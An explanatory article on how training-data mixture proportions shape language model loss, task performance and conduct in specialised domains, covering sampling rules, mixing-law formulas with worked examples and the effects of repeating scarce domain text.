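# Can data mixture proportions control what a language model does in a specialised domain?

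## What a data mixture is and what counts as control

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this by training on a huge collection of text, usually web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and program code. The data mixture is the percentage of each kind of text that its developers choose to include. A developer who wants a model that answers medical questions well could raise the share of medical text, and a government that wants a model fluent in its national language could ask for more text in that language. How much these percentages determine the model's answers depends on what happens between choosing the text and generating an answer.

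### Tokens, loss and domains

Models process text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The ratio varies with the language and with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Hindi and English model, gives 1.43 tokens per Hindi word for its own tokenizer and 4.66 for that of Qwen, a Chinese model family. For English the two were close, at 1.51 and 1.36. Developers usually state shares in tokens, so the same Hindi books can be a much larger percentage of one team's corpus than of another's.

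Training measures each of a model's predictions with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model receives the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The training algorithm averages these losses over many tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

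A language model learns both facts and attitudes from the text it is trained to predict. To finish the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it needs the name Virginia Woolf somewhere in its parameters. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model repeatedly trained on sentences such as "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with men. We would therefore expect the choice of training text to affect both what a model knows and the attitudes it picks up.

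A domain is a part of the training text grouped by source, subject or language. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) note in *Olmix*, a study of how to choose mixtures, that a domain can be as coarse as "web pages" or as fine as one topic within them. They write a mixture over *m* domains as a list of non-negative weights, *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, that add up to one. In a run of *R* tokens, domain *i* supplies *pᵢ* × *R* tokens. A medical weight of 0.05 in a run of one trillion tokens means 50 billion tokens of medical text. The domain loss is the model's average loss on text from that domain that the developers kept out of training.

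Two different percentages can describe the same domain. The stored share is the fraction of the collected corpus that the domain makes up, with each text counted once. The sampled share is its fraction of the tokens the model sees in training, repeats included. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) publish both sets of counts for *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the shares follow from them:

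| Domain in Olmo 3 pretraining | Stored share | Sampled share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The pool held 137 billion tokens of code and the run used 409 billion, so the model trained on the code about three times on average. The run used little more than half as many web page tokens as the pool held.

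### The stages of training

A percentage in a data mixture can mislead if the training stage isn't stated. Ettinger and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. They then added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, and a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens on long documents. Each stage had its own mixture. Code made up 6.9% of pretraining, while two code collections together made up 20% of midtraining. Because midtraining was so short, code was only about 7.1% of those two stages combined.

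Continued pretraining gives a finished model more next-token training on a new mixture, often one rich in legal or medical text or in a particular language. Jurafsky and Martin class it as a kind of fine-tuning. The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the two as separate phases, which is more convenient for discussing mixtures. Fine-tuning in this narrower sense means later training on a smaller set of examples, typically questions or instructions with good responses. Developers often follow it with training on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better. These two steps turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests and sometimes declines them.

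Retrieval happens only after all of this. When a user asks a question, the system searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. This does not change the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompts in general change the context and the activity inside the network, but not the weights. A hospital can therefore give a model a drug guideline even if no data mixture included medical text.

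### How developers set the shares

Proportional sampling draws from each domain in proportion to its share of the stored data. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common default in large-scale training. It keeps any domain from repeating much more than the others, but the largest domain dominates the mixture. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of language models for Southeast Asia, used a web corpus in which proportional sampling would have made English 94.3% of the text.

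Uniform sampling, at the opposite extreme, gives every domain the same weight. With twenty domains, each gets 5% of the training tokens whether it contains a trillion tokens or a million, so training repeats the smallest domains many times.

Temperature sampling covers the ground in between. If *pᵢ* is the stored share of domain *i*, the new share at temperature *T* is

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

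At *T* = 1 the shares don't change, and as *T* grows they move towards equality. For a corpus of 99% general web text and 1% medical papers, the formula at *T* = 2 takes the square roots of the shares, 0.995 and 0.1, and divides each by their sum, 1.095. This raises the medical share from 1% to 9.1%.

| Temperature *T* | Web text | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 99% | 1% |
| 1.43 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
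| 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 3.33 | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| very large (approaches uniform) | 50% | 50% |

Real models have been trained with the values in the middle. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists 1.43 for the multilingual model mBERT and 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5, while a later model, mmBERT, moved from 1.43 to 2 to 3.33 during training. The drawback is repetition. If the run in the example is as long as the corpus, a temperature of 3.33 makes the model read each medical paper about twenty times. *UniMax* (2023) limits repetition by splitting the training budget evenly among languages, with a cap of *N* passes through each. If an even share would mean more than *N* passes through a language, that language gets *N* passes and the others share the rest of the budget.

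All these rules use only the sizes of the domains, without checking what the trained model can do. Developers can check this with trial runs, usually in three steps. They train many small proxy models, each on a different mixture. They fit a formula that predicts performance from the weights (often called a mixing law when it predicts domain loss). Then they search for the mixture with the best predicted result and train the large model on it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained about five proxy models per domain, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens each. They also limited repetition to roughly four to seven passes. They still set some proportions by hand, holding code at 25% and web text at 75% while they tuned the balance among programming languages.

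The benefit of tuning a mixture is less settled than the method's popularity suggests. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues report that their tuned mixtures beat proportional sampling by about 12% on a suite of tasks, for a one-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that most methods find weights only slightly better than uniform sampling, and sometimes worse. The two findings use different baselines and set-ups, so they don't strictly conflict. Most of these methods also optimise average performance over many tasks, and the mixture with the best average may not reach the standard someone needs in one field.

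### Who wants a particular share, and for what

Makers of specialist models want in-depth knowledge of one field, but general web text contains a limited amount of it. *LegalMidm* (2026), for instance, describes a Korean legal model built by further training on legal text.

National-language projects start from the complaint that their languages are underrepresented in training data. Pundalik and colleagues put the share of Indian languages in the training data of Meta's Llama models at 0.01%, and they set out to give such languages 25% of their own corpus. (Their token counts for the first phase, 1.52 trillion Hindi tokens out of 5 trillion, come to 30%.) They argue that fine-tuning cannot make up for what pretraining left out. In Switzerland, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) pretrained *Apertus* on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text allocated to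 languages other than English. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a British project that instead added Welsh to an existing model that did not support it.

Governments have reasons beyond fluency to care about what a model is trained on. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for public bodies, warns that a model without local context can misread policy and alienate citizens, and says national statutes and case-law standards should be available either in the parameters or through retrieval. Governments also regulate training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their corpus to comply with the data provisions of the European Union's AI Act by leaving out text whose owners had objected or whose licence did not allow the use. A rule could go further and fix a percentage for a language or a field. This would appeal to regulators who want proof of compliance, because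 an inspector could in principle check the percentage before anyone queries the model.

### Three things a model can be said to do

These groups do not all want the same result. Domain loss is the most closely tied to the mixture and the easiest to measure, because it can be tested on any unseen text from the field, but it is also the furthest from what users care about. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity, which is the loss in another form, is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers.

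Correct answers on domain tasks are a separate outcome. A common test is MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including medicine and law. For local knowledge, *MSQA* (2026) asks factual questions written natively in many languages. CroissantLLM, a small French-oriented model, answered 13.10% of its French questions correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B, a general model of the same size, answered 3.57%. The two models differ in architecture and training goals as well as in data, so the comparison cannot show that a larger French share caused the gap. Translation is also a task, and a model can get it partly right. The first Apertus model translated from German into Romansh, a Swiss national language, better than comparable models did, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that it had trouble keeping to the right one of the language's six varieties. For the new version, the developers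 included 5,000 translation examples per variety in fine-tuning.

Conduct covers the values a model expresses, its tone, and what it refuses. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money. One response declines and points out that embezzling is a felony, while the other gives instructions that begin with fake expense reports. A model with a low loss on legal text could give either response. So a law ministry that wants sound citations and a regulator that worries about harmful advice could both ask for "more legal text" but want quite different results.

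### Four tests of reliable control

Almost any change to the mixture changes the model somehow, but a percentage gives reliable control over one of these outcomes only if it passes four tests.

To count as control, a data mixture should have an effect whose direction and size are predictable before training starts. Even the direction is not always obvious. *LegalMidm* reports that a model whose pretraining was continued on legal text alone did worse on most legal tasks than one whose training also included general text, so increasing the share of legal text helped only up to a point.

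The effect should hold when the model or the training run grows. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues trained small and large models on the same mixtures and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from proxy models of 15 million parameters or more had a rank correlation above 0.89 with those from one-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.73 for one-million-parameter proxies. This is encouraging, but a ranking by average score gives little indication of how large the effect in one field will be. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, code and mathematics speed up learning when data is limited, but their extra benefit shrinks as the token count rises, so longer runs may benefit from a larger share of more varied web text.

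The effect should stay within the domain. This is difficult because shares add up to one, so a larger medical share means a smaller share for something else. When Ettinger and colleagues compared their tuned mixture of web topics with the proportional one, average performance over 54 tasks improved, but 13 tasks got worse. The losses were small, but the mixture came from a search for the best average. Losses could be larger when someone sets a share for other reasons, without such a search.

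Finally, the effect should survive later training. A share set in pretraining gives little control if a week of fine-tuning erases its effect, and anyone who has the finished parameters can fine-tune them again. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this for conduct. Its four model variants differed in the text about AI systems in their pretraining data, and all four then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same preference training. The variants pretrained on favourable accounts of AI behaviour were still better aligned than the baseline.

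## Predicting domain loss from the shares in the mixture

Researchers can predict domain loss from a data mixture better than any other outcome. They use mixing laws, which are formulas fitted to trial runs on small models. Most of these laws began as empirical fits, and theorists have since tried to explain why they work. The predictions are good within the range of mixtures that the researchers tried. In most of these laws, a domain's loss depends on both its own share and what fills the rest of the mixture.

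### Fitting a curve to small training runs

To find a formula, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with mixtures of two domains, code from GitHub and general web text. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures containing between 25% and 75% code. Part of the loss on each domain stayed the same whatever the mixture. When they subtracted that constant, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the domain's share rose. Each extra percentage point of code therefore reduced the remainder for code by the same fraction.

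For more domains they extended this to

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_{ij}\, h_j\Big)$$

Here *Lᵢ* is the loss on domain *i*, *hⱼ* is the share of domain *j* in the mixture, and *m* is the number of domains. The constant *cᵢ* is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and *kᵢ* scales the part that can change. Each *tᵢⱼ* measures how training text from domain *j* affects the loss on domain *i*, and is negative if the text lowers that loss and positive if it raises it. The coefficients hold for one model size and one length of training.

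Ye and colleagues tested the formula on code, books and web text. They trained models on 32 mixtures, fitted the coefficients to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web text. A forecast that ignored the mixture and always gave the midpoint between the highest and lowest loss would have been off by 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105, so the formula reduced the error by more than 90% in each domain.

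In the same results, some domains respond to the mixture far more than others. The loss on code ranged from about 1 to 3, while the loss on web text stayed between about 3.0 and 3.3. This is probably because training on books helps a model a lot with web pages, and vice versa, but neither helps much with code.

A version of the exponential form with a separate exponential term for each domain predicted loss on code and web text slightly better, but it needed seven coefficients per domain instead of five, and Ye and colleagues preferred the simpler form.

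Fitting the law on full-sized models would cost more than it saved, so they extrapolated in stages:

1. They trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, with 30 billion tokens per run.
2. For each mixture and size, they fitted a curve to the loss over the course of training and extended it to 100 billion tokens.
3. For each mixture, they fitted another curve to the loss as the model grew and extended it to one billion parameters.
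4. They fitted the mixing law to these extrapolated losses and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the chosen mixture of RedPajama, an open training corpus. After 73% of the training steps, it matched the final loss of a model trained on the corpus's default mixture. Training on the default mixture would have taken an estimated 48% more steps to reach the loss it had at the end.

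Other methods find a mixture on small models and use it unchanged on a large one. *RegMix* (2025) describes training 512 models of one million parameters each, fitting a regression to their results, and using the best predicted mixture for a model 1,000 times larger. This assumes that the best mixture for a small model is also best for a large one, which Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) call "rank invariance" in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model theory. In the *Olmix* comparison, the rankings from one-million-parameter proxies were the least reliable. DoReMi, an earlier method, aims to improve the worst-performing domain instead of the average. It trains a small reference model, then trains a proxy while shifting weight towards the domains where the proxy lags furthest behind the reference. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the mixture from their law gave a lower loss than DoReMi's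 mixtures.

### A worked example with four domains

Suppose that a fitted law for medical text has *c* = 2.0 and *k* = 1.0, with *t* = −1.5 for medicine, −0.8 for biology, −0.2 for web text and +0.1 for code. These coefficients are invented for illustration. With 20% medicine, 50% web text and 30% biology, the sum in the exponent is

$$(-1.5 \times 0.2) + (-0.2 \times 0.5) + (-0.8 \times 0.3) = -0.64$$

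and the predicted medical loss is 2.0 + exp(−0.64), or about 2.53. If code replaces the biology, the sum is −0.37 and the loss is about 2.69.

| Medicine | Biology | Web text | Code | Predicted medical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 2.53 |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 2.69 |
| 37% | 0% | 50% | 13% | 2.53 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.61 |

A developer who used code in place of biology would have to raise the medical share from 20% to about 37% to get the same medical loss. A mixture of half biology and half web text, with no medical text, would have a lower medical loss than one with 20% medicine and 30% code.

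The shares add up to one, so raising medicine's share means lowering another, and the effect on the exponent depends only on the difference between their coefficients. Moving ten percentage points from code to medicine lowers the exponent by 0.16, while moving them from biology lowers it by 0.07. Even if the law is exactly right, predicting the effect of ten more points of medicine requires knowing which share they come from.

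Real interactions may be weaker than the invented ones. When Ye and colleagues fitted the law to five broad groups of text, a group's own share mattered most. Most groups had little effect on each other, though dialogue helped with internet text, and symbolic text such as code hurt performance on prose. But the "academic" group puts medicine and biology together, so this experiment could not show how much one helps the other.

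### Two other formulas

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put model size and training length into the same formula as the shares. Their additive law for the loss on one target domain is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_j C_j h_j^{\gamma_j}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constants *A*, *α*, *B* and *β* determine how fast the loss falls as *N* and *D* grow, and *E* is a lower bound on the loss. *Cⱼ* measures how useful text from domain *j* is for the target, and *γⱼ* describes how that usefulness changes as the domain's share grows. The shares are in a separate term from *N* and *D*, so the best mixture is the same at every model size. In a second version, the joint law, *A* and *B* depend on the shares, so the best mixture can change with scale.

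They fitted both versions to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven domains, and then predicted the losses of three-billion-parameter models on new mixtures. The average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint one. The additive law's error ranged from 0.31% on C4, a collection of web pages, to 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law lowered the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the error on code from 1.17% to 2.51%.

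Errors of one or two per cent matter because loss often varies by only a few per cent between mixtures. In the three-domain experiment by Ye and colleagues, always guessing the midpoint for web text would have been wrong by little more than 3%. An error of 4% on Wikipedia could easily be as large as the effect of changing the mixture.

The range of shares used for fitting also matters. Shukor and colleagues gave every domain at least 10% of the mixture, but specialised text often has a much smaller share. For example, scientific papers with LaTeX source made up 0.9% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Shukor and colleagues also assumed an unlimited supply of fresh text, whereas *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* identifies repetition as a central influence on the loss when a domain's data is scarce.

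The trial runs also took a lot of computation, about four times as much in total as one of the team's seven-billion-parameter runs. This figure overstates the problem, because a later analysis found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit, and commercial training runs are far larger.

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, proposed a formula in which only a domain's own share counts:

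$$L_i = \frac{A_i}{h_i^{\alpha_i}}\left(\frac{B_i}{s^{\beta_i}} + C_i\right)$$

Here *s* is the number of training steps. *Bᵢ*, *βᵢ* and *Cᵢ* describe how the loss falls during training, while *Aᵢ* and *αᵢ* describe the effect of the share. In the worked example, this formula would give the same medical loss whether the remaining 30% was biology or code. If the formula were exactly right, setting a domain's percentage would control its loss much more directly.

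Ge and colleagues used models of about 280 million parameters and corpora of 22 and 7 domains. In their best-known result, they predicted the loss at the end of a training run with an average error below 0.2%, using data that included earlier points in the same run. The mixture did not change, so this is weak evidence about the effect of shares. For a fairer test, they fitted the law to four mixtures and predicted two others. On the 22-domain corpus, it explained 97% of the variation in loss over training for the average domain and 79% for the worst. Loss always falls a great deal during training, which makes high percentages easier to reach.

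The formulas differ most at small shares. In the BiMix formula, every doubling of a share lowers the loss by the same percentage, so going from 1% to 2% helps as much as going from 20% to 40%. In the exponential formula, going from 1% to 2% helps only as much as going from 20% to 21%, if the text being replaced is the same. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws like BiMix's because the predicted loss becomes infinite as the share approaches zero, whereas real models do reasonably well on domains they have never seen. Both formulas also give smooth curves, which suit average loss better than individual facts, because a model may start to learn a fact quite suddenly.

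### Why domains affect each other

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) try to derive how domains interact from a simple picture of learning. They treat knowledge as a huge number of separate skills. The most common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, are useful in every domain, while the rare ones belong to a single domain. For example, knowing how two drugs interact doesn't help a model predict a tax statute. Within a domain, the frequency of skills follows a power law, with a few very common skills and many rare ones.

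A model can learn only a limited number of skills, and training favours those that lower the training loss most. After the shared skills, the model learns each domain's rare skills in order of frequency, down to some cutoff. A larger medical share makes every medical skill more frequent in training, so the model learns more of them. Since its total capacity is fixed, it then learns fewer skills from other domains. Dai and Zheng call this capacity competition. It explains why a domain's loss can change while its own share stays the same, since the other domains may have started to take up more or less of the model's capacity.

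The second part of their explanation is noise. Even when a model has room for a skill, it learns the skill badly from a handful of examples. More tokens from a domain reduce this error, and some domains need more of them than others. Together the two effects give

$$L_i \approx c_i\, x_i^{-b_i} + \frac{A_i}{(D h_i)^{a_i}} + E_i$$

The cutoff *xᵢ* is how far the model gets down domain *i*'s list, and it depends on all the shares and on the model's size. *D* × *hᵢ* is the number of training tokens from domain *i*, *Eᵢ* is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are constants for the domain. Dai and Zheng prove this approximation for linear regression, a much simpler system than a language model, so the theory has to be judged by how well it fits real training runs.

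They tested it on 64 existing models of one billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. They fitted each formula to some of the models and predicted the losses of the rest:

| Formula | Average relative error | Average absolute error | Coefficients for 17 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Ye and colleagues) | 6.99% | 0.059 | 323 |
| *RegMix* regression | 6.48% | 0.136 | 289 |
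| BiMix | 2.96% | 0.144 | 34 |
| Additive (Shukor and colleagues) | 2.21% | 0.052 | 595 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity only | 2.06% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity and noise | 1.53% | 0.034 | 85 |

Their full formula did best on both measures, with about a seventh as many coefficients as the additive law. The other formulas ranked differently on the two measures. The exponential law had the worst relative error but a good absolute error, probably because it missed mainly in domains with a low loss, where a small miss is a large percentage. BiMix did well on relative error but worst on absolute error, so this comparison doesn't settle how much accuracy a formula loses by ignoring the other shares. Dai and Zheng fitted the rival formulas themselves, using different methods for different formulas, so another team might get somewhat different numbers.

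The theory also worked on larger models than the ones it was fitted to. Dai and Zheng used coefficients from 200-million-parameter models to choose a mixture for a 700-million-parameter model. This mixture gave a lower loss than both the best mixture at the small size and the one from the additive law. In a test with seven domains, they fitted their formula only to 122-million-parameter models and used it to choose a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model. That mixture gave the same loss as one from the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted to many more runs, including some at the larger size.

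The theory's weak point for medicine is its assumption that each rare skill belongs to only one domain. Medicine and biology share many specialised facts, but in this theory biology's rare skills can only compete with medicine's. Dai and Zheng found in a simulation that the fit stayed good when up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped at random. They still list closely related domains as a case where the theory needs work.

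*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh et al., 2026) uses terms for pairs of domains to estimate directly how they help or hinder each other when they occur together. Hamidieh and colleagues then trained models on the mixtures that their estimates rated best and worst, and the models ranked in the predicted order. This supports the idea that combinations of domains matter, though predicting an order is easier than predicting the size of a loss.

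### Training on a mixture that differs from the target

Dai and Zheng show that when domains only compete for the model's capacity, the best training proportions are the ones the model will meet in use. If 10% of users' questions are about medicine, the best share of medicine in the training text is also 10%. With noise, the best proportions differ from those in use, because the first examples from a domain reduce the error much more than later ones do.

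An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 90% of a model's use is general and 10% is medical, the two domains are equally hard, and the error in each domain is one divided by its share of the training data. Training on the same 90/10 split gives an average error of 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2.0. Training on 75% general and 25% medical text gives 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6. The general error rises by a fifth, but the medical error falls by 60%, and the average improves even though medicine's share of the training data is far above its share of use.

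Dai and Zheng cite a more general mathematical result from *Shift Is Good* (Medvedev and colleagues, 2025), that training on proportions that differ from the target's almost always improves performance on the target. Matching each language's training share to its share of speakers might be defensible as fairness, but it would usually not give the lowest average loss across all speakers. How far to depart from the target depends on how hard each domain is to learn, which developers have to measure.

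### How the best mixture changes with model size

Under the additive law, the best mixture is the same for a small model and a large one. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, report results that give a reason to doubt this. They trained small, medium and large models on a mixture of mathematics and "knowledge" text, such as textbooks and reference works. For mathematics, the improvement from the small model to the large one was 2.4 times the improvement from the small model to the medium one. For knowledge text, it was 4.3 times. More of the large model's extra capacity had evidently gone to knowledge text than to mathematics.

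Their law, CAMEL, starts from the same idea of limited capacity as the theory of Dai and Zheng. Li and colleagues assume that each dataset is a blend of a few hidden components, such as factual recall and reasoning, and arrive at

$$L = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{q_i^{\alpha_i} N^{\beta_i}}$$

Here *qᵢ* is the share of component *i* in the whole training mixture, *N* is the model's size, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. Since *qᵢ* and *N* appear in the same fraction, the effect of a share depends on the model's size. Five components gave the best predictions.

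Li and colleagues worked with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. They fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active, and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion, 1.2 billion of them active. The training text had five domains: English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge. As the model grew, the best share of knowledge text rose and the best shares of mathematics and code fell. A percentage that suits one model may therefore be wrong for a larger one, even if the developers want the same thing from both.

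On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the large model scored 0.532 with the CAMEL mixture, 0.526 with a mixture from the laws of Shukor and colleagues, 0.519 with one from the law of Ye and colleagues, and 0.496 with a mixture designed by hand. CAMEL's lead over the hand-designed mixture looks substantial, but chance differences between training runs could explain its small lead over the mixture from Shukor and colleagues. The CAMEL mixture also scored lower than that mixture on MATH, a set of competition problems (0.372 against 0.399), though it scored higher on a programming test (0.451 against 0.421).

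These results come from a narrow range of mixtures. Li and colleagues started from one human-designed mixture and raised or lowered one domain at a time by a fifth of its share, so a domain at 10% would have moved between 8% and 12%. They did this only in a final training stage of 20 billion tokens, and their derivation assumes that the mixture changes only slightly. The law is therefore good for adjusting a mixture that already works, but it gives much less reason for confidence about what would happen if a regulator tripled the share of legal text.

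### Whether tuned mixtures beat uniform sampling

The mixtures these laws recommend often don't clearly beat simple rules, although they should if the laws are this accurate. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared existing methods and found that none was consistently better than giving every domain the same weight. The survey by Chen and colleagues still describes uniform and proportional sampling as strong baselines, because they require almost no computation and behave predictably.

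*Aioli* also offers an explanation, which is that the methods rely on poor estimates of how loss responds to the shares. Chen, Hu and their co-authors showed that each method they studied, including DoReMi, amounts to minimising the average loss under some mixing law, stated or unstated. When they measured how loss responded to the shares, they found that the methods' coefficients were inaccurate. Their own method estimates the coefficients during training and adjusts the shares accordingly. When other methods learned their shares from shorter runs, it improved on them by up to 12 points of perplexity. If this explanation is right, better estimates should make tuning more worthwhile.

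The best evidence for that comes from Shukor and colleagues, who trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each, with a different mixture of the same seven domains for each model. One mixture minimised the predicted average loss over the training domains. Another minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use for fine-tuning. The other two were uniform and proportional.

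| Mixture | Median score on a group of standard tasks | MMLU | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 |
| Tuned for average loss | 56 | 32 | 60 |
| Uniform | 53 | 30 | 46 |
| Proportional | 52 | 25 | 51 |

Both tuned mixtures beat uniform sampling here, but the choice of target mattered at least as much as the tuning. On MMLU, tuning for average loss gained two points over uniform sampling, and changing the target to OpenHermes gained another five. The mixture made no difference on some other tasks, such as Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where all four models scored 65. Only one model was trained on each mixture, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

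Dai and Zheng report a similar advantage on loss for smaller models, of 122 to 310 million parameters. The mixture from their theory beat uniform sampling in every comparison. The objection in *Aioli* was fair for the methods available at the time, but only part of it applies to newer laws. The remaining gains are mostly modest.

Shares can have a large effect on individual domains even when tuning them improves the average only modestly. Uniform sampling already gives every domain a reasonable amount of text, so a change that improves one domain usually worsens another, and the average hardly moves. In the three-domain experiment by Ye and colleagues, the loss on code changed by about 2 points across mixtures, while the loss on the combined validation text stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1. For someone who cares about a single field, the prediction for that field is more useful than the average.

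A developer who changes the corpus also has to fit the law again before relying on the old percentages. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a test in which a model of 684 million parameters used shares that Ye and colleagues had tuned for a different collection of text. These shares gave lower perplexity than *Chameleon*'s own mixture on scientific papers (7.55 against 8.31) and slightly lower perplexity on code, but higher perplexity on books (45.06 against 39.23) and on both collections of web text. The result doesn't count against the law itself, because the borrowed shares were not meant for this corpus.

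## How repeating scarce domain text changes what a percentage means

Most mixing laws assume that a developer can always find more fresh text from a domain. Medicine, law and many languages have only so much text, so keeping their share fixed in a longer training run means showing the model the same text more often. The repetition count is

$$r = \frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

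where *h* is the domain's sampled share, *D*<sub>total</sub> is the number of tokens in the run, and *D*<sub>target</sub> is the number of different tokens the developer has from the domain. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of medical text and gives it 10% of the mixture. A run of 100 billion tokens contains 10 billion medical tokens, so the model reads each text once. A run of 1 trillion tokens goes through the collection ten times, and a run of 15 trillion, the length of the Apertus pretraining, goes through it 150 times.

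| Tokens in the run | Repeats at a 10% share | Share that gives ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 100% |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 10% |
| 15 trillion | 150 | 0.67% |

"10% medical text" can mean very different kinds of training, because a longer run repeats the same limited text more times. In the longest run, the developer would have to cut the medical share below 1% to keep the number of repeats at ten.

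### The four-repeat rule

Developers routinely repeat some training data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text and less than one pass through its main web collection. For several years developers treated about four passes as the sensible limit, based on experiments that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. Those experiments used models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, about four passes through a dataset helped almost as much as the same amount of fresh text, further passes brought meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at about 40.

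*MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a large commercial model, reports a similar limit. Good text remained useful for four passes, but training on low-quality text more than twice substantially reduced performance.

Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole training set, whereas a developer with too little medical text repeats only that text and fills the rest of the run with fresh web pages. Their rule gives the number of times text can be repeated while remaining almost as useful as fresh text. A developer who can't get more medical text instead needs the number of repeats that gives the lowest medical loss, which can be much higher.

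### Up to twenty repeats in a mixture

Anastasiia Sedova and three colleagues at Apple looked for that number in more than 2,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. Their models had 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed German web text with English web text and limited the German to between 50 million and 1 billion unique tokens. They did the same with French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, and web pages that a quality filter had rated highly. Most runs used about 100 tokens per parameter, enough for repetition to help at first and then hurt.

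When the German share was high and the German collection small, the loss on unseen German text fell at first and then rose sharply. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Sedova and colleagues found that its onset depended on how many times the collection was repeated, however that count was reached. At a 20% share, a run of 14 billion tokens goes through a collection of 1 billion tokens about three times and a collection of 50 million about 56 times, so the same share can be safe with the larger collection and harmful with the smaller one. Larger models overfitted sooner in their results, so the threshold is stable only for models of similar size. Their claim that only the repetition count matters is therefore a little too strong.

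The number of repetitions that gave the lowest German loss rose with run length, reaching 15 to 20. This is much higher than four repetitions, probably because the fresh English text keeps giving the model something new to learn, which makes memorising the German less damaging. Larger models overfitted sooner than smaller ones but still reached a lower minimum loss, so scarce data was no reason to prefer a small model.

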